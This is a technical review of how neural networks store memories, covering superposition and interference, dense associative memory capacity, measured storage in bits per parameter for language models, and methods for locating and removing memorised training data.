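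Memorising and generalising can also coexist in one network. Jermyn repeated one example five times in a dataset of 30,000, and the network stored that example alongside four general features instead of five. When more than five examples were repeated, the network stored five of them and no general features. Jermyn's rough argument compares how much each option lowers the loss. Learning a feature helps on the T(1 − S) examples that contain it. Memorising an example that appears R times helps R times with each of its n(1 − S) active features. Memorising should therefore lower the loss more once R exceeds a value proportional to T/n. The experiments roughly agreed when T/n was large, but memorising took more repeats than predicted when T/n was small.

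A memory can in principle be isolated in the first regime, where a training example has its own direction that could be removed. In the second, most examples leave no separate trace, because each has only contributed to features that many others share. Real networks probably contain both regimes. In a digit classifier with 512 hidden units, a few training images, which tended to be oddly drawn digits, scored almost 100 times higher than typical images on a measure of how far each image has a direction to itself. Henighan and colleagues considered the evidence that these images were memorised far from conclusive, though they found that interpretation tempting.

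### A network that recognises eight names

A small handcrafted network shows how thresholds can stop facts from interfering with each other even when every neuron helps store several of them. The network must accept the names of eight famous athletes, such as Babe Ruth and Peyton Manning, and reject mixtures such as Peyton Ruth. Each first name and each last name has its own input, which is 1 when the name is present and 0 otherwise.

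The network has six neurons. Each athlete has a three-digit binary code, and for each digit one neuron serves the four athletes with a 0 there and another serves the four with a 1. Each neuron computes

ReLU(first name + last name − 1)

where a name counts as 1 if it belongs to one of the neuron's four athletes. The bias of −1 means that one matching name is not enough. A correct name activates exactly three neurons, one per digit. A mixed name activates a neuron only where the two codes agree, and since two different codes differ in at least one digit, it activates at most two. The output adds up the active neurons and subtracts 2.5. Peyton Manning scores 0.5, Peyton Ruth scores −0.5, and Babe Jordan, whose codes disagree everywhere, scores −2.5.

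Doubling the number of athletes takes only two more neurons, so 12 neurons can handle 64 names. The storage is distributed, and removing a neuron makes the network forget four athletes at once. But setting the three weights from "Babe" to zero makes it forget only Babe Ruth. In this network, whether you can remove one memory without affecting others depends on which part you change.

A trained network with six neurons used this mechanism only in part. A couple of its neurons counted as evidence for valid names in roughly the way just described. Others formed pairs that counted as evidence against invalid names by subtraction. In such a pair, each first name adds a score and its matching last name subtracts the same score. For example, Babe adds 1 and Ruth subtracts 1, while Peyton adds 2 and Manning subtracts 2. A valid name therefore totals zero. Peyton Ruth totals 1, which activates one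 neuron of the pair, and a negative total activates the other.

Two neurons of this kind can recognise any number of names, provided that no two people share a first or last name and the scores stay distinct. They do this without storing separate facts in superposition, because every valid name maps to the same point. The pair's output therefore gives later layers no information about which athlete was recognised. A network that recognises more names than it has neurons does not necessarily store them in superposition.

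### Interference weights

When features share dimensions, the weights that connect them overlap too. In the toy model, the effective connection from one feature to another is an entry of the matrix U = WᵀW. The network only has to copy each feature, so ideally each feature would connect only to itself. In the pentagon, however, feature 1 also has a connection of 0.31 to feature 2 and one of −0.81 to feature 3. These two connections don't reflect any relationship between the features. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) calls connections that exist only because features share space "interference weights".

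Two methods can identify connections that cause interference. The first compares each connection with its ideal value, the value it would have if every feature had its own dimension, and treats the difference as interference. The second ablates the connection and measures the change in the loss. If the loss stays the same or falls, the connection was not useful.

The first test compared corresponding connections in two networks trained from different random starting points. Each network had 100 features in 20 dimensions, with each feature active 2% of the time. The useful connections were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. In this easy case, the useful connections were also larger. But in a second model, with 128 features in 16 dimensions and a more complicated task, useful and interfering connections overlapped in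 size, as they also appear to do in a small language model. When the sizes overlap, discarding the small connections removes some useful ones and keeps some interfering ones.

Neither definition is practical for a large model. The number of possible connections grows with the square of the number of features, so ten million features have 100 trillion possible connections. Olah and colleagues tried signs of a useful connection that are easier to compute, such as its average effect on the feature it feeds, and these showed some promise. They present all of this as preliminary and ask readers to have low confidence in it.

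One example complicates the idea that each memory is a separate component added to the weights. Suppose a network has to double two features that point in opposite directions along the same dimension. A single weight of 2 doubles both. If each doubling were a separate component, the two would add up to a weight of 4, and both results would be wrong. Changing the weight also can't remove just one of the doublings, because any change affects both features equally.

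### Overlap that matters in use

The angle between two features shows how much they could interfere, but not how much they do. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, define the effective interference between features i and j as

Iᵢⱼ = ρᵢⱼ πᵢⱼ Mᵢⱼ

where ρᵢⱼ is the overlap between their directions, πᵢⱼ is the share of inputs on which both are active, and Mᵢⱼ is the average product of their strengths on those inputs. Consider two features with an overlap of 0.8 that are active together once in 100,000 inputs, with a joint strength of 4. Their effective interference is 0.000032. Two others overlap by only 0.05 but are active together on one input in 50, with a joint strength of 1. Theirs is 0.001, about 30 times larger.

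The measure was applied to sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that rewrite another network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. These autoencoders had 16,384 directions, used about 40 at a time, and worked on one layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. During training, the overall overlap between directions rose while the effective interference fell from its peak. In the most constrained version, directions that were often active together moved towards right angles, while the others remained free to overlap.

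In the autoencoders with a bias, each feature's learned bias also nearly cancelled the average crosstalk that arrived while the feature was active. The bias subtracts the same amount every time, so it doesn't correct the variation around that average.

Less constrained autoencoders kept a good deal of interaction. In the version with separate weights for detecting features and reconstructing activations, positive and negative interactions together were about 40 to 50% of the squared size of the reconstruction. Much of this was positive, meaning that related directions reinforced each other. Costa and Tolooshams warn that the sign does not show whether an interaction helps or harms the result. They also measured the autoencoder's features, which may not be the ones the language model uses.

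Iᵢⱼ does not count crosstalk between an active feature i and an inactive feature j, however close j came to a false reading. It describes the interference that remains after a threshold has decided which features are active. In the linear memory, which has no threshold, even two keys that never occur together can interfere.

### Sharper functions and their cost in hidden units

The Hopfield network also lets every stored pattern influence every update. Dense Hopfield networks weaken the poor matches with a steeper function. Krotov and Hopfield (2016), in *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition*, write the network's energy, a quantity that each update lowers or leaves unchanged, as

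E = −Σ F(ξ·σ)

where σ is the current state of the N neurons, ξ is a stored pattern, and the sum runs over all stored patterns. With F(x) = x² this is the ordinary Hopfield network. With F(x) = xⁿ, each pattern pushes the neurons with a force roughly proportional to its overlap with the current state, raised to the power n − 1.

In a network of 1,000 neurons, the correct pattern has an overlap of 1,000 with itself, and a random wrong pattern has one of about 32. Raising both to a higher power n widens the gap. Comparing the push from the correct pattern with the combined noise from all the others shows that a large network can recall about Nⁿ⁻¹/(2(2n − 3)!! log N) random patterns without error, where (2n − 3)!! is the product of the odd numbers up to 2n − 3.

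| Power n | Push from the correct pattern against a typical wrong one | Patterns recalled without error (N = 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 to 1 | about 70 |
| 3 | 1,000 to 1 | about 24,000 |
| 4 | 32,000 to 1 | about 4.8 million |

The capacity in the first row is below the familiar limit of 0.14N because it allows no errors. Simulations in *Memory as an Energy Landscape* (2026) support the change in the power of N, though the exact formula underestimated the capacity of the small networks tested. *The Exponential Capacity of Dense Associative Memories* (2023) describes how capacity grows exponentially with N if F is an exponential function.

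These figures count only the neurons that hold the pattern. With n = 3, the network needs a connection for every group of three neurons, not just every pair. In *Large Associative Memory Problem in Neurobiology and Machine Learning*, Krotov and Hopfield (2020) showed that adding hidden units gives the same behaviour with ordinary pairwise connections. Each hidden unit holds one pattern in its weights and applies the steep function to that pattern's overlap, so the network cannot store more patterns than it has hidden units. Storing 24,000 patterns of 1,000 neurons takes at least 24,000 hidden units and 24 million weights, so the gain per weight is far smaller than the gain per neuron.

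The steep function also changes how the network stores memories. Krotov and Hopfield trained networks with 2,000 hidden units on handwritten digits. At low powers (n = 2 or 3), the units did not look like digits, and the network combined several of them to recognise each digit. At high powers, a single best match dominated, and units resembled whole digits. A very sharp function therefore suppresses interference largely by returning to local storage, with one unit per memory. Recognition was best at intermediate powers.

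*A Biologically Plausible Dense Associative Memory with Exponential Capacity* (Kafraj, Krotov and Latham, 2026) describes a network in which each hidden unit switches on whenever its input exceeds a threshold, whatever the other hidden units do. In the paper's analysis, a unit that should be on receives an input of about 1 and one that should be off receives about 0. Crosstalk adds noise with a standard deviation of at most about √(H/V), where H is the number of hidden units and V the number of visible ones. With 100 visible units for each hidden one, that is at most about 0.1, so a threshold of 0.5 is at least about five standard deviations from either value and crosstalk rarely switches a unit wrongly. Almost any combination of hidden units is then stable, which gives about 2ᴴ stable states.

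Those 2ᴴ states are all combinations of the same H components, so they are not arbitrary memories. Kafraj and colleagues trained a network with 50 hidden units on 60,000 handwritten digits and obtained 57,913 distinct stable states. The network had only 39,200 connection weights, fewer than one per image, so it could not have stored each image in full. It recalled recognisable versions of the digits, built from parts that many of them share. Deleting a hidden unit would alter every image that uses that unit.

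## How many memories fit in a given number of weights

The number of memories a network can hold depends on how much information each one contains, so researchers usually measure capacity in bits per parameter. Parameters are all the numbers that training adjusts, including biases.

### Counting facts and counting bits

A choice among M equally likely answers contains log₂ M bits. A birth city from a list of 200 contains 7.6 bits. A birth date with 12 possible months, 28 days and 200 years contains 16 bits. A model that has learned only the month has stored 3.6 of those 16 bits, but it will nearly always give the wrong date, so counting correct answers underestimates how much it has stored.

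The number of facts a network can store also depends on how many errors are acceptable. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024), a small trained transformer had to memorise random answers between 1 and 512, at 9 bits each, and got 80% of them right. That amounts to about 6.5 bits per answer, because correcting the errors would take about 0.7 bits per answer to mark which are wrong, plus 9 bits for each wrong one. Simply counting 80% of the bits would give 7.2 per answer, which leaves out the 0.7 bits needed to mark the errors.

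Measuring bits directly avoids a cut-off. If a model gives the right answer probability q, someone who has the model still needs −log₂ q bits to specify that answer, and the model supplies the rest. If the model gives the right birth city a probability of one half, 1 bit is still needed, so the model has supplied 6.6 of the 7.6 bits.

Measuring capacity in bits also makes networks of different sizes easier to compare. At the d² limit of the linear memory, n = d²/(2 log n) and each answer contains log₂ n bits. Multiplying the two cancels the logarithms and gives about 0.72d² bits, or 0.72 bits per weight at any size.

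### Two bits per parameter for biographies

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained language models on biographies of invented people. A program picked each person's birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and gender at random, which gives 47.6 bits per person, and wrote them into varied English sentences. With the losses converted to bits, their capacity ratio is

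R = N[(log₂ N₀ − p₁) + (log₂ S₀ − p₂)] / P

where N is the number of people, N₀ the number of possible names, S₀ the number of possible attribute combinations and P the number of parameters. The losses p₁ and p₂ are the bits the model still lacks, on average, for a name and for a person's attributes. Even a perfect model can't predict which person the next biography will describe, so p₁ can't fall below log₂ N. What remains is knowledge of which names exist. With a million people and 160 million possible names, that is 7.3 bits per person.

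The models ranged from 1 million to 500 million parameters. After 1,000 exposures to each fact, the peak ratio was consistently at least 2 bits per parameter, and no model exceeded 2.3. When the data contained no more than 1.8 bits per parameter, the models learned nearly all of it. After only 100 exposures, the peak was about 1 bit per parameter.

Models cannot always use these bits to answer questions. When each person had just one biography with fixed wording, the models stored almost as much, but they could answer almost no questions about what they had stored, even after further training on question answering.

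### 3.6 bits per parameter for random sequences

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured memorisation by training models on random sequences instead of natural language. Each sequence had 64 tokens, the units of text that a language model reads, and each token was chosen at random from 2,048 options. A token therefore contains 11 bits of information and a sequence contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits, and learning one sequence doesn't help to predict another. The amount memorised is the total information in the dataset minus the number of bits needed to encode the dataset with the model's help.

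For each model, Morris and colleagues increased the number of training sequences until the total amount memorised stopped rising. A model with 6.86 million parameters levelled off at about 25 million bits, equivalent to some 36,000 complete sequences. The average over all model shapes was 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit numbers and 3.83 with 32-bit numbers. They treat these values as lower bounds, because training may not find the best possible weights.

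Doubling the precision of the weights increased capacity by only 9%, so most of the extra digits did not store data. Allen-Zhu and Li similarly found that their models still stored 2 bits per parameter after the weights were rounded to 8-bit numbers, but only 0.7 after rounding to 4 bits.

Limited precision also explains why some theoretical results look far better than these rates. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that roughly √N parameters are enough to memorise N facts. A million yes-or-no facts would then fit in about 1,000 parameters, but each would have to hold around 1,000 bits.

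### Why the rates differ

The biography models also had to learn grammar, sentence templates and how to connect a name with the right attribute. The capacity ratio doesn't count any of that, whereas it counts every token in a random sequence. *Linger and Lose* (Paudel and Sheshappanavar, 2026) applied both methods to the same 16-bit models. The method of Morris and colleagues gave capacities 1.55 to 2.13 times as high as the other method did, reaching 3.0 to 3.3 bits per parameter for models with 10 and 25 million parameters. Much of the gap therefore seems to come from how capacity is measured, although this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the data from that of the formula.

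Training time is a less convincing explanation. Morris and colleagues trained for a million steps in batches of 2,048 sequences, so a model trained on 36,000 sequences saw each one about 57,000 times. But Basareh and colleagues allowed up to 40,000 exposures per fact and still measured only 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter on their larger datasets.

Basareh and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on random triples of the form (Paris, capital of, France) and searched for the narrowest model that got every triple right. From 45 to 49,920 triples, the necessary width grew only with the logarithm of their number. They contrast this with earlier reports that the number of parameters must grow in proportion to the number of facts, and they attribute those reports to short training and limited tuning.

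However, width doesn't capture most of the model's growth, because each entity adds its own row of numbers to the embedding table, which turns tokens into vectors. With 49,920 triples, the model was only 19 numbers wide, but the table held 99% of its parameters. When all parameters are counted, capacity levelled off near 2 bits per parameter, so total storage still grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

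The table also makes the storage less shared than it first appears. Each entity had three facts of 14 bits each, or 42 bits, and its row of 19 numbers provides about 42 bits at 2.2 bits per number. The same row also represents the entity when it is the answer to another question, so the storage isn't strictly local. In a further test, Basareh and colleagues kept the number of facts at 9,216 but cut the number of entities from 9,216 to 96 by using more relations. The necessary width rose from 6 to 45. About three-quarters of the parameters then lay outside the table, and the model still stored about 1.8 bits per parameter.

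Other tests give a wider spread. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured small sets of extra weights trained on top of a pretrained model and reported at least 2.00 bits per parameter for one of them. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the approach of Morris and colleagues to random labels in another kind of transformer and found about 0.8 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the two best-known rates into a range of 2 to 4 bits, but the 0.8 result suggests this range does not hold for every design and task.

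A dataset that is too large can also make the measured capacity misleading. In some of the adapter tests, the measured capacity was zero on the largest dataset. In one model, training had reduced the bits needed to encode an unseen random sequence from 1,068 to about 840. But every training sequence still took at least the 704 bits needed to encode it without a model, and the formula counts only savings below that level.

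### A model with one billion parameters

A model with one billion parameters can store 2 billion bits at the biography rate and 3.6 billion at the random-sequence rate. Dividing these totals by the number of bits each fact takes gives the number of facts the model can store. The table also includes the rate of 1 bit per parameter for facts seen only 100 times.

| Fact to store | Cost in bits | At 1 bit per parameter | At 2 bits | At 3.6 bits |
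|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth city, from 200 | 7.6 | 131 million | 262 million | 471 million |
| Birth date | 16.0 | 62 million | 125 million | 225 million |
| All six attributes of a person | 47.6 | 21 million | 42 million | 76 million |

These estimates assume that the model stores nothing else and already knows which names exist. They also extrapolate from smaller models, since Allen-Zhu and Li tested models up to half this size and Morris and colleagues measured capacity in much smaller ones. The numbers in the last column are probably too high for facts in ordinary sentences, because they use a rate measured on data without any language to learn.

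Related facts can take fewer weights to store. Basareh and colleagues found that a smaller model was enough when the data contained symmetric relations, such as "is a sibling of", where one fact implies another.

### Hand-coded and trained weights

Measuring how many memories a network can store does not show how its weights store them. One way to test an explanation is to set the weights by hand as it describes and check whether they store as many memories as trained weights do.

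One experiment measured storage in small multilayer perceptrons, which are networks of fully connected layers, with a single hidden layer of ReLU neurons. Each network had to return the label randomly assigned to each pair of input tokens. At 90% accuracy, the number of these facts that trained networks could store grew as the model's dimension to the power 1.97. The number of weights grows as the square of the dimension, so storage was nearly proportional to the number of weights. Hand-coded networks had almost the same exponent, 1.93, but the trained networks stored about 9.7 times as many facts.

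In the hand-coded design, each label has a group of neurons, and the groups overlap. The input weights are −1, 0 or 1, chosen so that a pair of tokens activates no neurons in its own label's group but as many others as possible. Each label's score is minus the total activity of its group. The correct label therefore scores zero, and a wrong label scores below zero if at least one of its neurons is active. Crosstalk causes an error only when every neuron in a wrong label's group is inactive.

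The comparison between hand-coded and trained networks depends heavily on the accuracy criterion. When every fact had to be correct, the hand-coded networks stored about 1/27 as many facts as trained ones at one size, and the gap widened in larger networks. Keeping the hand-coded input weights and training only the output weights reduced the gap to a factor of about 3.5, whether all facts or only 90% had to be correct, so much of the hand-coded design's disadvantage at 90% came from its output weights.

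The trained networks also worked differently from the hand-coded one. They seemed to identify a label by its active neurons rather than its silent ones, and their weights were spread over a wider range of values. A hand-coded network could therefore match their capacity and still store facts in a different way.

Training a transformer's inner weights clearly affects how much it can store. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, the fully trained transformer stored 2.9 bits per parameter, while transformers that kept their random inner weights stored 0.4 bits per trainable parameter and recalled only 5% of the answers.

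### Frequency and the interference floor

Controlled experiments usually show every fact equally often, but some facts appear far more often than others in real training data. *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) proposes a model of recall that combines a fact's frequency with the network's size.

One model assumes that a fact's signal grows as a power of its frequency in the training data. A network recalls the fact if this signal is above the interference floor, which is the typical overlap between random directions, 1/√D in D dimensions. The model also assumes that larger networks have more dimensions for facts, so their floor is lower and they can recall rarer facts.

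To test this, Smith and colleagues asked 16 language models, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, for ten academic references on each of 24 topics. An automated service compared the references with bibliographic databases, and another model judged their relevance. This produced 3,661 references and 384 average scores, one for each model and topic. The best fit was

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

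where P is the model's size in billions of parameters, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic in the OpenAlex catalogue, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The fit explained 60% of the variation in quality. Model size alone explained 42%, and topic frequency added 18 percentage points.

For a topic with 1.2 million works, the formula predicts a quality of 0.26 for an 8-billion-parameter model and 0.81 for one with 405 billion. For a topic with 32 works, the predictions are 0.04 and 0.35. Increasing model size tenfold has the same predicted effect as increasing the number of works on the topic about 1,600-fold.

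Smith and colleagues warn that this is a model "rather than a derivation". Their data fit the S-shaped curve but don't rule out other curves, and can't be used to test the separate assumptions about signal, dimensions and frequency. The model also simplifies the floor by making it depend only on the size of the network, whereas crosstalk in a linear memory grows with the number of stored memories. The same pattern could arise without crosstalk if larger networks needed fewer exposures to learn a fact.

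Larger models recalled less-cited papers as well as famous ones, which also supports the role of frequency. The correct references from Llama 3.1 8B had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. But citations and catalogue counts are only proxies for what was in the training data, and the study is observational and covers only English-language academic references.

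### Beyond capacity

When all memories are equally frequent, none has an obvious advantage. In the random-sequence experiments, the total number of bits stored stayed roughly constant once a model was full, so doubling the dataset roughly halved the average bits stored per sequence. It also became hard to tell whether an average sequence had been in the training data. The totals for some of the largest random datasets fell below the plateau, but Morris and colleagues expected them to rise with more training. On ordinary text, exceeding capacity coincided with a shift from storing examples to learning features that many examples share.

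When some sequences appear more often than others in training, the rare ones are usually the first to be missing from memory, often because the model never learned them. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) trained transformers on sequences whose frequency fell steadily with their rank. The models learned common sequences first, and larger models learned sequences further down the ranking. Rarer sequences also took fewer presentations to learn. In the 12-layer models, a sequence 100 times further down the ranking needed only about one twenty-fifth as many presentations, provided the model could learn it at all.

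Other training data can reduce a model's capacity for useful facts. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed useful biographies with seven times as much junk text about other invented people, most of whom appeared less than once. With 100 exposures to each useful fact, the capacity for those facts fell by a factor of 20. Even with 1,000 exposures, it was 1.3 times lower than with 100 exposures and no junk. Highly repetitive junk did no harm. Marking the useful text with a special token reduced the 20-fold loss to a factor of two. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) cites related work in which mixing data sources abruptly changed which facts a model learned, and pruning the data made better use of limited capacity.

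Measured capacity can fall without a model losing many facts. Paudel and Sheshappanavar trained models whose inner weights could take only three values. At 25 million parameters and full load, measured capacity first rose and then collapsed to 9% of a comparable 16-bit model's. The damage was concentrated in one item, the birth month, which the models had never predicted better than chance. They became confidently wrong about it, and because the formula adds up all the losses, this cancelled credit for facts they still knew. Predictions of names, birth days and birth years barely changed.

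A model can also answer wrongly because it fails to recall a fact it has stored. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) estimates that frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro had stored 95 to 98% of the facts tested. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts the model had not stored fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, while a growing share of the remaining errors came from failed recall. For models like these, counting every wrong answer as a missing fact would underestimate how much the weights store.

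## Whether trained networks hold memories in neurons or in directions

Capacity measurements show how much a network stores but not where. A memory could be stored in single neurons, which researchers can test by switching them off one at a time, or along a direction, which is a fixed combination of many neurons or weights. In the earlier example of a neuron with two weights, changing one memory without affecting the other required changing both weights together, so testing the weights one at a time would not have found that combination.

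### Memorised images and the layers of a network

In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) investigated where image classifiers store single training examples. They gave a random 10% of the training images a wrong label. A network that learns to label a particular frog as a lorry must have memorised that image, because it couldn't have worked out the wrong label from the other images. They ran three tests, mostly on a small network called ResNet-9, of a common view at the time that the last few layers do the memorising.

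Gradient accounting measures the size of the gradient that a group of images produces in each layer's weights during training. The mislabelled images were only a tenth of the data, but their combined gradient was about as large as that of all the correctly labelled images, and no single layer stood out. While the network was learning the wrong labels, the two groups' gradients pointed in largely opposite directions, with a cosine similarity below −0.75 in every layer for most of that time.

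Layer rewinding returns one layer to its weights from an earlier stage of training and leaves the other layers unchanged. Until the 30th of 50 passes through the data, the network predicted the assigned label for fewer than 20% of the mislabelled images. Yet rewinding one of the final layers to its weights from before the 30th pass had little effect on the memorised labels. The layers that did matter varied between types of network, and they also mattered for correctly labelled images.

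In the third test, Maini and colleagues reset one layer to its starting weights, froze the others, and retrained that layer on correctly labelled images only. For most layers, the network again gave nearly all the mislabelled images their wrong labels, even though the retraining data did not include them. The other layers must therefore hold enough information to reproduce those labels. The test is less conclusive when the network fails to reproduce them. On MNIST, a handwritten-digit dataset, the network reproduced more than 70% of the wrong labels at one point while one layer was retraining, but less than 10% by the end. Some weights for that layer would have preserved most of the memories, but training moved past them.

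### Five channels can change an answer

Maini and colleagues then searched for the units that each answer depends on. In most layers a unit was a channel, a group of neurons that apply the same filter at every position in the image. At each step, the search zeroed the unit whose removal was estimated to hurt performance most on the chosen image and least on other training images. It stopped when the network's answer changed. This took 5.1 removals on average for a mislabelled image and 15.7 for a correctly labelled one. In both cases the units were scattered over several layers. Accuracy on the rest of the training set was about 10% higher after removing the units for a mislabelled image than after removing those for a correctly labelled one.

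The results for layers and for channels are compatible if a memorised label depends on many small contributions and losing a few of the largest can change the answer. Suppose 100 channels each add 1 to the score of the memorised label, and the image's true label scores 95. Removing six of those channels lowers the memorised label's score to 94 and changes the answer, although 94 channels still support it. The number of channels that must be removed to change the answer therefore depends on the margin between the two scores as well as on how concentrated the memory is. Memorised labels may well have small margins, because what the network has learned about frogs in general counts against labelling a particular frog a lorry.

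Many memorised images must depend on the same units in different combinations, because the network has too few units for each image to have its own. Of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, 5,000 had wrong labels. At five units per image with no sharing, the network would need 25,000 units, several times more than a network of this size has.

### Example-tied dropout

Training can confine a network's memories to chosen neurons. Ordinary dropout switches off random neurons during training. Maini and colleagues designed a version called example-tied dropout, which keeps a fixed share of the neurons in each layer always on. It assigns each training example a small set of the remaining neurons, which are on only when that example comes up. The always-on neurons receive every example, so they can learn what the examples have in common, and each example's own neurons can learn what is peculiar to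 it. After training, the method switches off all the example-specific neurons.

| Dataset | Mislabelled images given their wrong label | Accuracy on correctly labelled training images | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.3% → 3.1% | 99.9% → 90.8% | 79.3% → 82.7% |
| MNIST | 100% → 0.1% | 100% → 99.2% | 99.0% → 99.3% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 99.6% → 1.4% | 99.9% → 95.8% | 89.5% → 89.6% |

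The 3.1% for CIFAR-10 is close to what a network would score if it had never been trained on the wrong labels. If such a network had the same 82.7% accuracy on new images, it would misclassify 17.3% of them. Each image has nine possible wrong labels, so about one error in nine would match the assigned label by chance, or 1.9% of the images. Most of the correctly labelled images that the network lost were ambiguous, unusual or already mislabelled in the original dataset, so it had probably memorised those too.

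The effect came from tying neurons to examples, not just from using fewer neurons at a time. Networks with ordinary dropout or with most of their weights removed still memorised over 99% of the wrong labels. The separation also weakened as more neurons were always on. In one series of tests, raising the always-on share from 10% to 60% increased the proportion of wrong labels that survived from 2.8% to 6.9%.

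These results show that a network can store memories in their own neurons, but they don't show that networks trained in the usual way do so. Later designs called memorisation sinks apply a similar idea to language models.

### Finding a memory in a language model

Language models are a harder test because a memorised passage is made of ordinary words that the model also needs for everything else. In 2024, Chang, Thomason and Jia built two benchmarks for methods of locating memorised text. The first, INJ, writes new text into a small, known set of weights and checks whether a method finds them. The second, DEL, uses text the model memorised in its original training, switches off the neurons a method selects, and checks what the model forgets. According to *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025), the methods found neurons that contributed to a memorised text, but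 removing them often also damaged the model's memory of other texts. By the four tests for a memory trace, those neurons were often necessary but not specific.

In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) continued training partly trained Pythia language models with chosen passages inserted into the data, to control what the models memorised. The models needed a fair amount of repetition to memorise a passage word for word. Versions from later in training memorised more readily, even when the passages were unlike the rest of the training data. This suggests that memorising does more than fill empty storage, since a better model would otherwise have no obvious advantage. Huang and colleagues also found that recall starts from distributed internal states that encode high-level features, and relies heavily on the model's general ability to produce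 language.

They also found that methods for removing memorised text often fail when the prompt changes. After gradient ascent, which trains the model to make the text less likely, the models reproduced an average of 19 tokens exactly, but 35 when the test varied the position of the prompt. For another method, which fine-tuned only a small share of the weights, the averages were 23 and 36. Much of the text was still in the weights, and the edits had mainly blocked one way of reaching it.

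Researchers often support a claim about where a network stores a fact by editing that place and showing that the network's answer changes. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase and colleagues argue that this is weak evidence. A successful edit doesn't show that the edit was needed there, that no other place would have worked better, or that stronger signs of storage lead to better edits. They found surprising differences between the places that localisation methods identify and the places where edits work.

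Two linear layers are enough to show how this can happen. A key k of length 1 passes through the first matrix to give h = W₁k, and the second matrix turns h into the output W₂h. To change the output for this key by Δ, an editor can add Δhᵀ to W₂ if h has length 1, or add δkᵀ to W₁ if W₂δ = Δ. Both edits work regardless of where the network originally stored the fact, because each adds a correction between the key and the output.

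### Sorting directions by loss curvature

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo and colleagues (2025) looked for memorised material in directions that cross many neurons. The curvature of the loss along a direction is how sharply the loss bends upwards as the weights move that way. Earlier studies had found high curvature around memorised examples, because a small change in the weights can destroy an exact memory. Merullo and colleagues instead averaged the curvature over a large sample of text, and on this average the directions that hold memorised material have low curvature.

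Suppose one direction in the weights has a curvature of 100 for one memorised passage out of 1,000 and zero for the rest, so its average curvature is 0.1. Another direction has a curvature of 1 for every passage, so its average is 1. The first direction is sharper for the memorised passage but flatter on average. A low average therefore marks directions that matter to few inputs.

The method handles one weight matrix W at a time. Merullo and colleagues ran about 20 million tokens of text through the model and recorded the activation vector a that entered the matrix and the gradient g of the loss at its output. From these they computed two averages:

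A = average of aaᵀ

G = average of ggᵀ

The eigenvectors vⱼ of A are perpendicular directions in the input space, and each eigenvalue μⱼ is the mean squared size of the inputs along vⱼ. The eigenvectors uᵢ of G are perpendicular directions in the output space, and each eigenvalue λᵢ measures how strongly the loss responds to changes in the output along uᵢ. An approximation called K-FAC estimates the curvature of the loss along the weight direction uᵢvⱼᵀ as λᵢμⱼ. This estimate is low if inputs rarely point along vⱼ or if changing the output along uᵢ hardly affects the loss.

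The original matrix is a weighted sum of these directions:

W = Σ Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ, where Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ

To edit it, Merullo and colleagues kept enough of the pairs with the highest λᵢμⱼ to make up 60% of the total curvature, and set the coefficients of the rest to zero. They edited only two of the three matrices in each feed-forward block, in layers 23 to 25 of OLMo-2, a language model with 7 billion parameters. Kwon and colleagues also report that engram weights are concentrated in some of a model's matrices.

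The test measured how often the model, given 64 tokens of a passage from its training data, could reproduce the next 48 exactly. A second test used famous quotations. The perplexity column shows how uncertain the model was about ordinary text, so lower is better.

| Edit | Training passages recited exactly | Quotations recited exactly | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
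| Remove low-curvature directions | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| Remove weak singular directions | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |
| Switch off selected weights (BalancedSubnet) | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |

BalancedSubnet uses a list of memorised passages to learn which individual weights to switch off. It worked on passages like those on its list but left most of the quotations intact. Removing directions affected both the passages and the quotations, and needed such a list only to choose which layers to edit. This comparison favours directions over individual weights, but the methods also differ in aim, since BalancedSubnet targets particular passages.

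The evidence for curvature itself is less clear. The third row comes from a simpler edit that does not use the data and removes the directions that W amplifies least, and in this model it worked about as well. The curvature edit had a clearer advantage in a version with 1 billion parameters, where 27.7% of the quotations survived it, compared with 39.6% for the simpler edit. In an image classifier trained with 10% random labels, both edits reduced the memorised labels from 81.6% to 3.5%, but the curvature edit raised accuracy on new images from 67.0% to 71.7%, while the simpler one raised it to 67.8%.

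Every edit had some harmful side effect on the language models. The curvature edit raised the 7-billion-parameter model's perplexity on ordinary text by 20%. Memorised and ordinary text activated the same directions, but to different degrees. At layer 22, the flattest half of the directions responded 23% more strongly to memorised passages than to other text, while the most curved tenth responded 26% more strongly to other text.

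### What else the flat directions support

The same edit affected some of the model's abilities much more than others.

| Task | Share of the original accuracy that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics, mostly arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |

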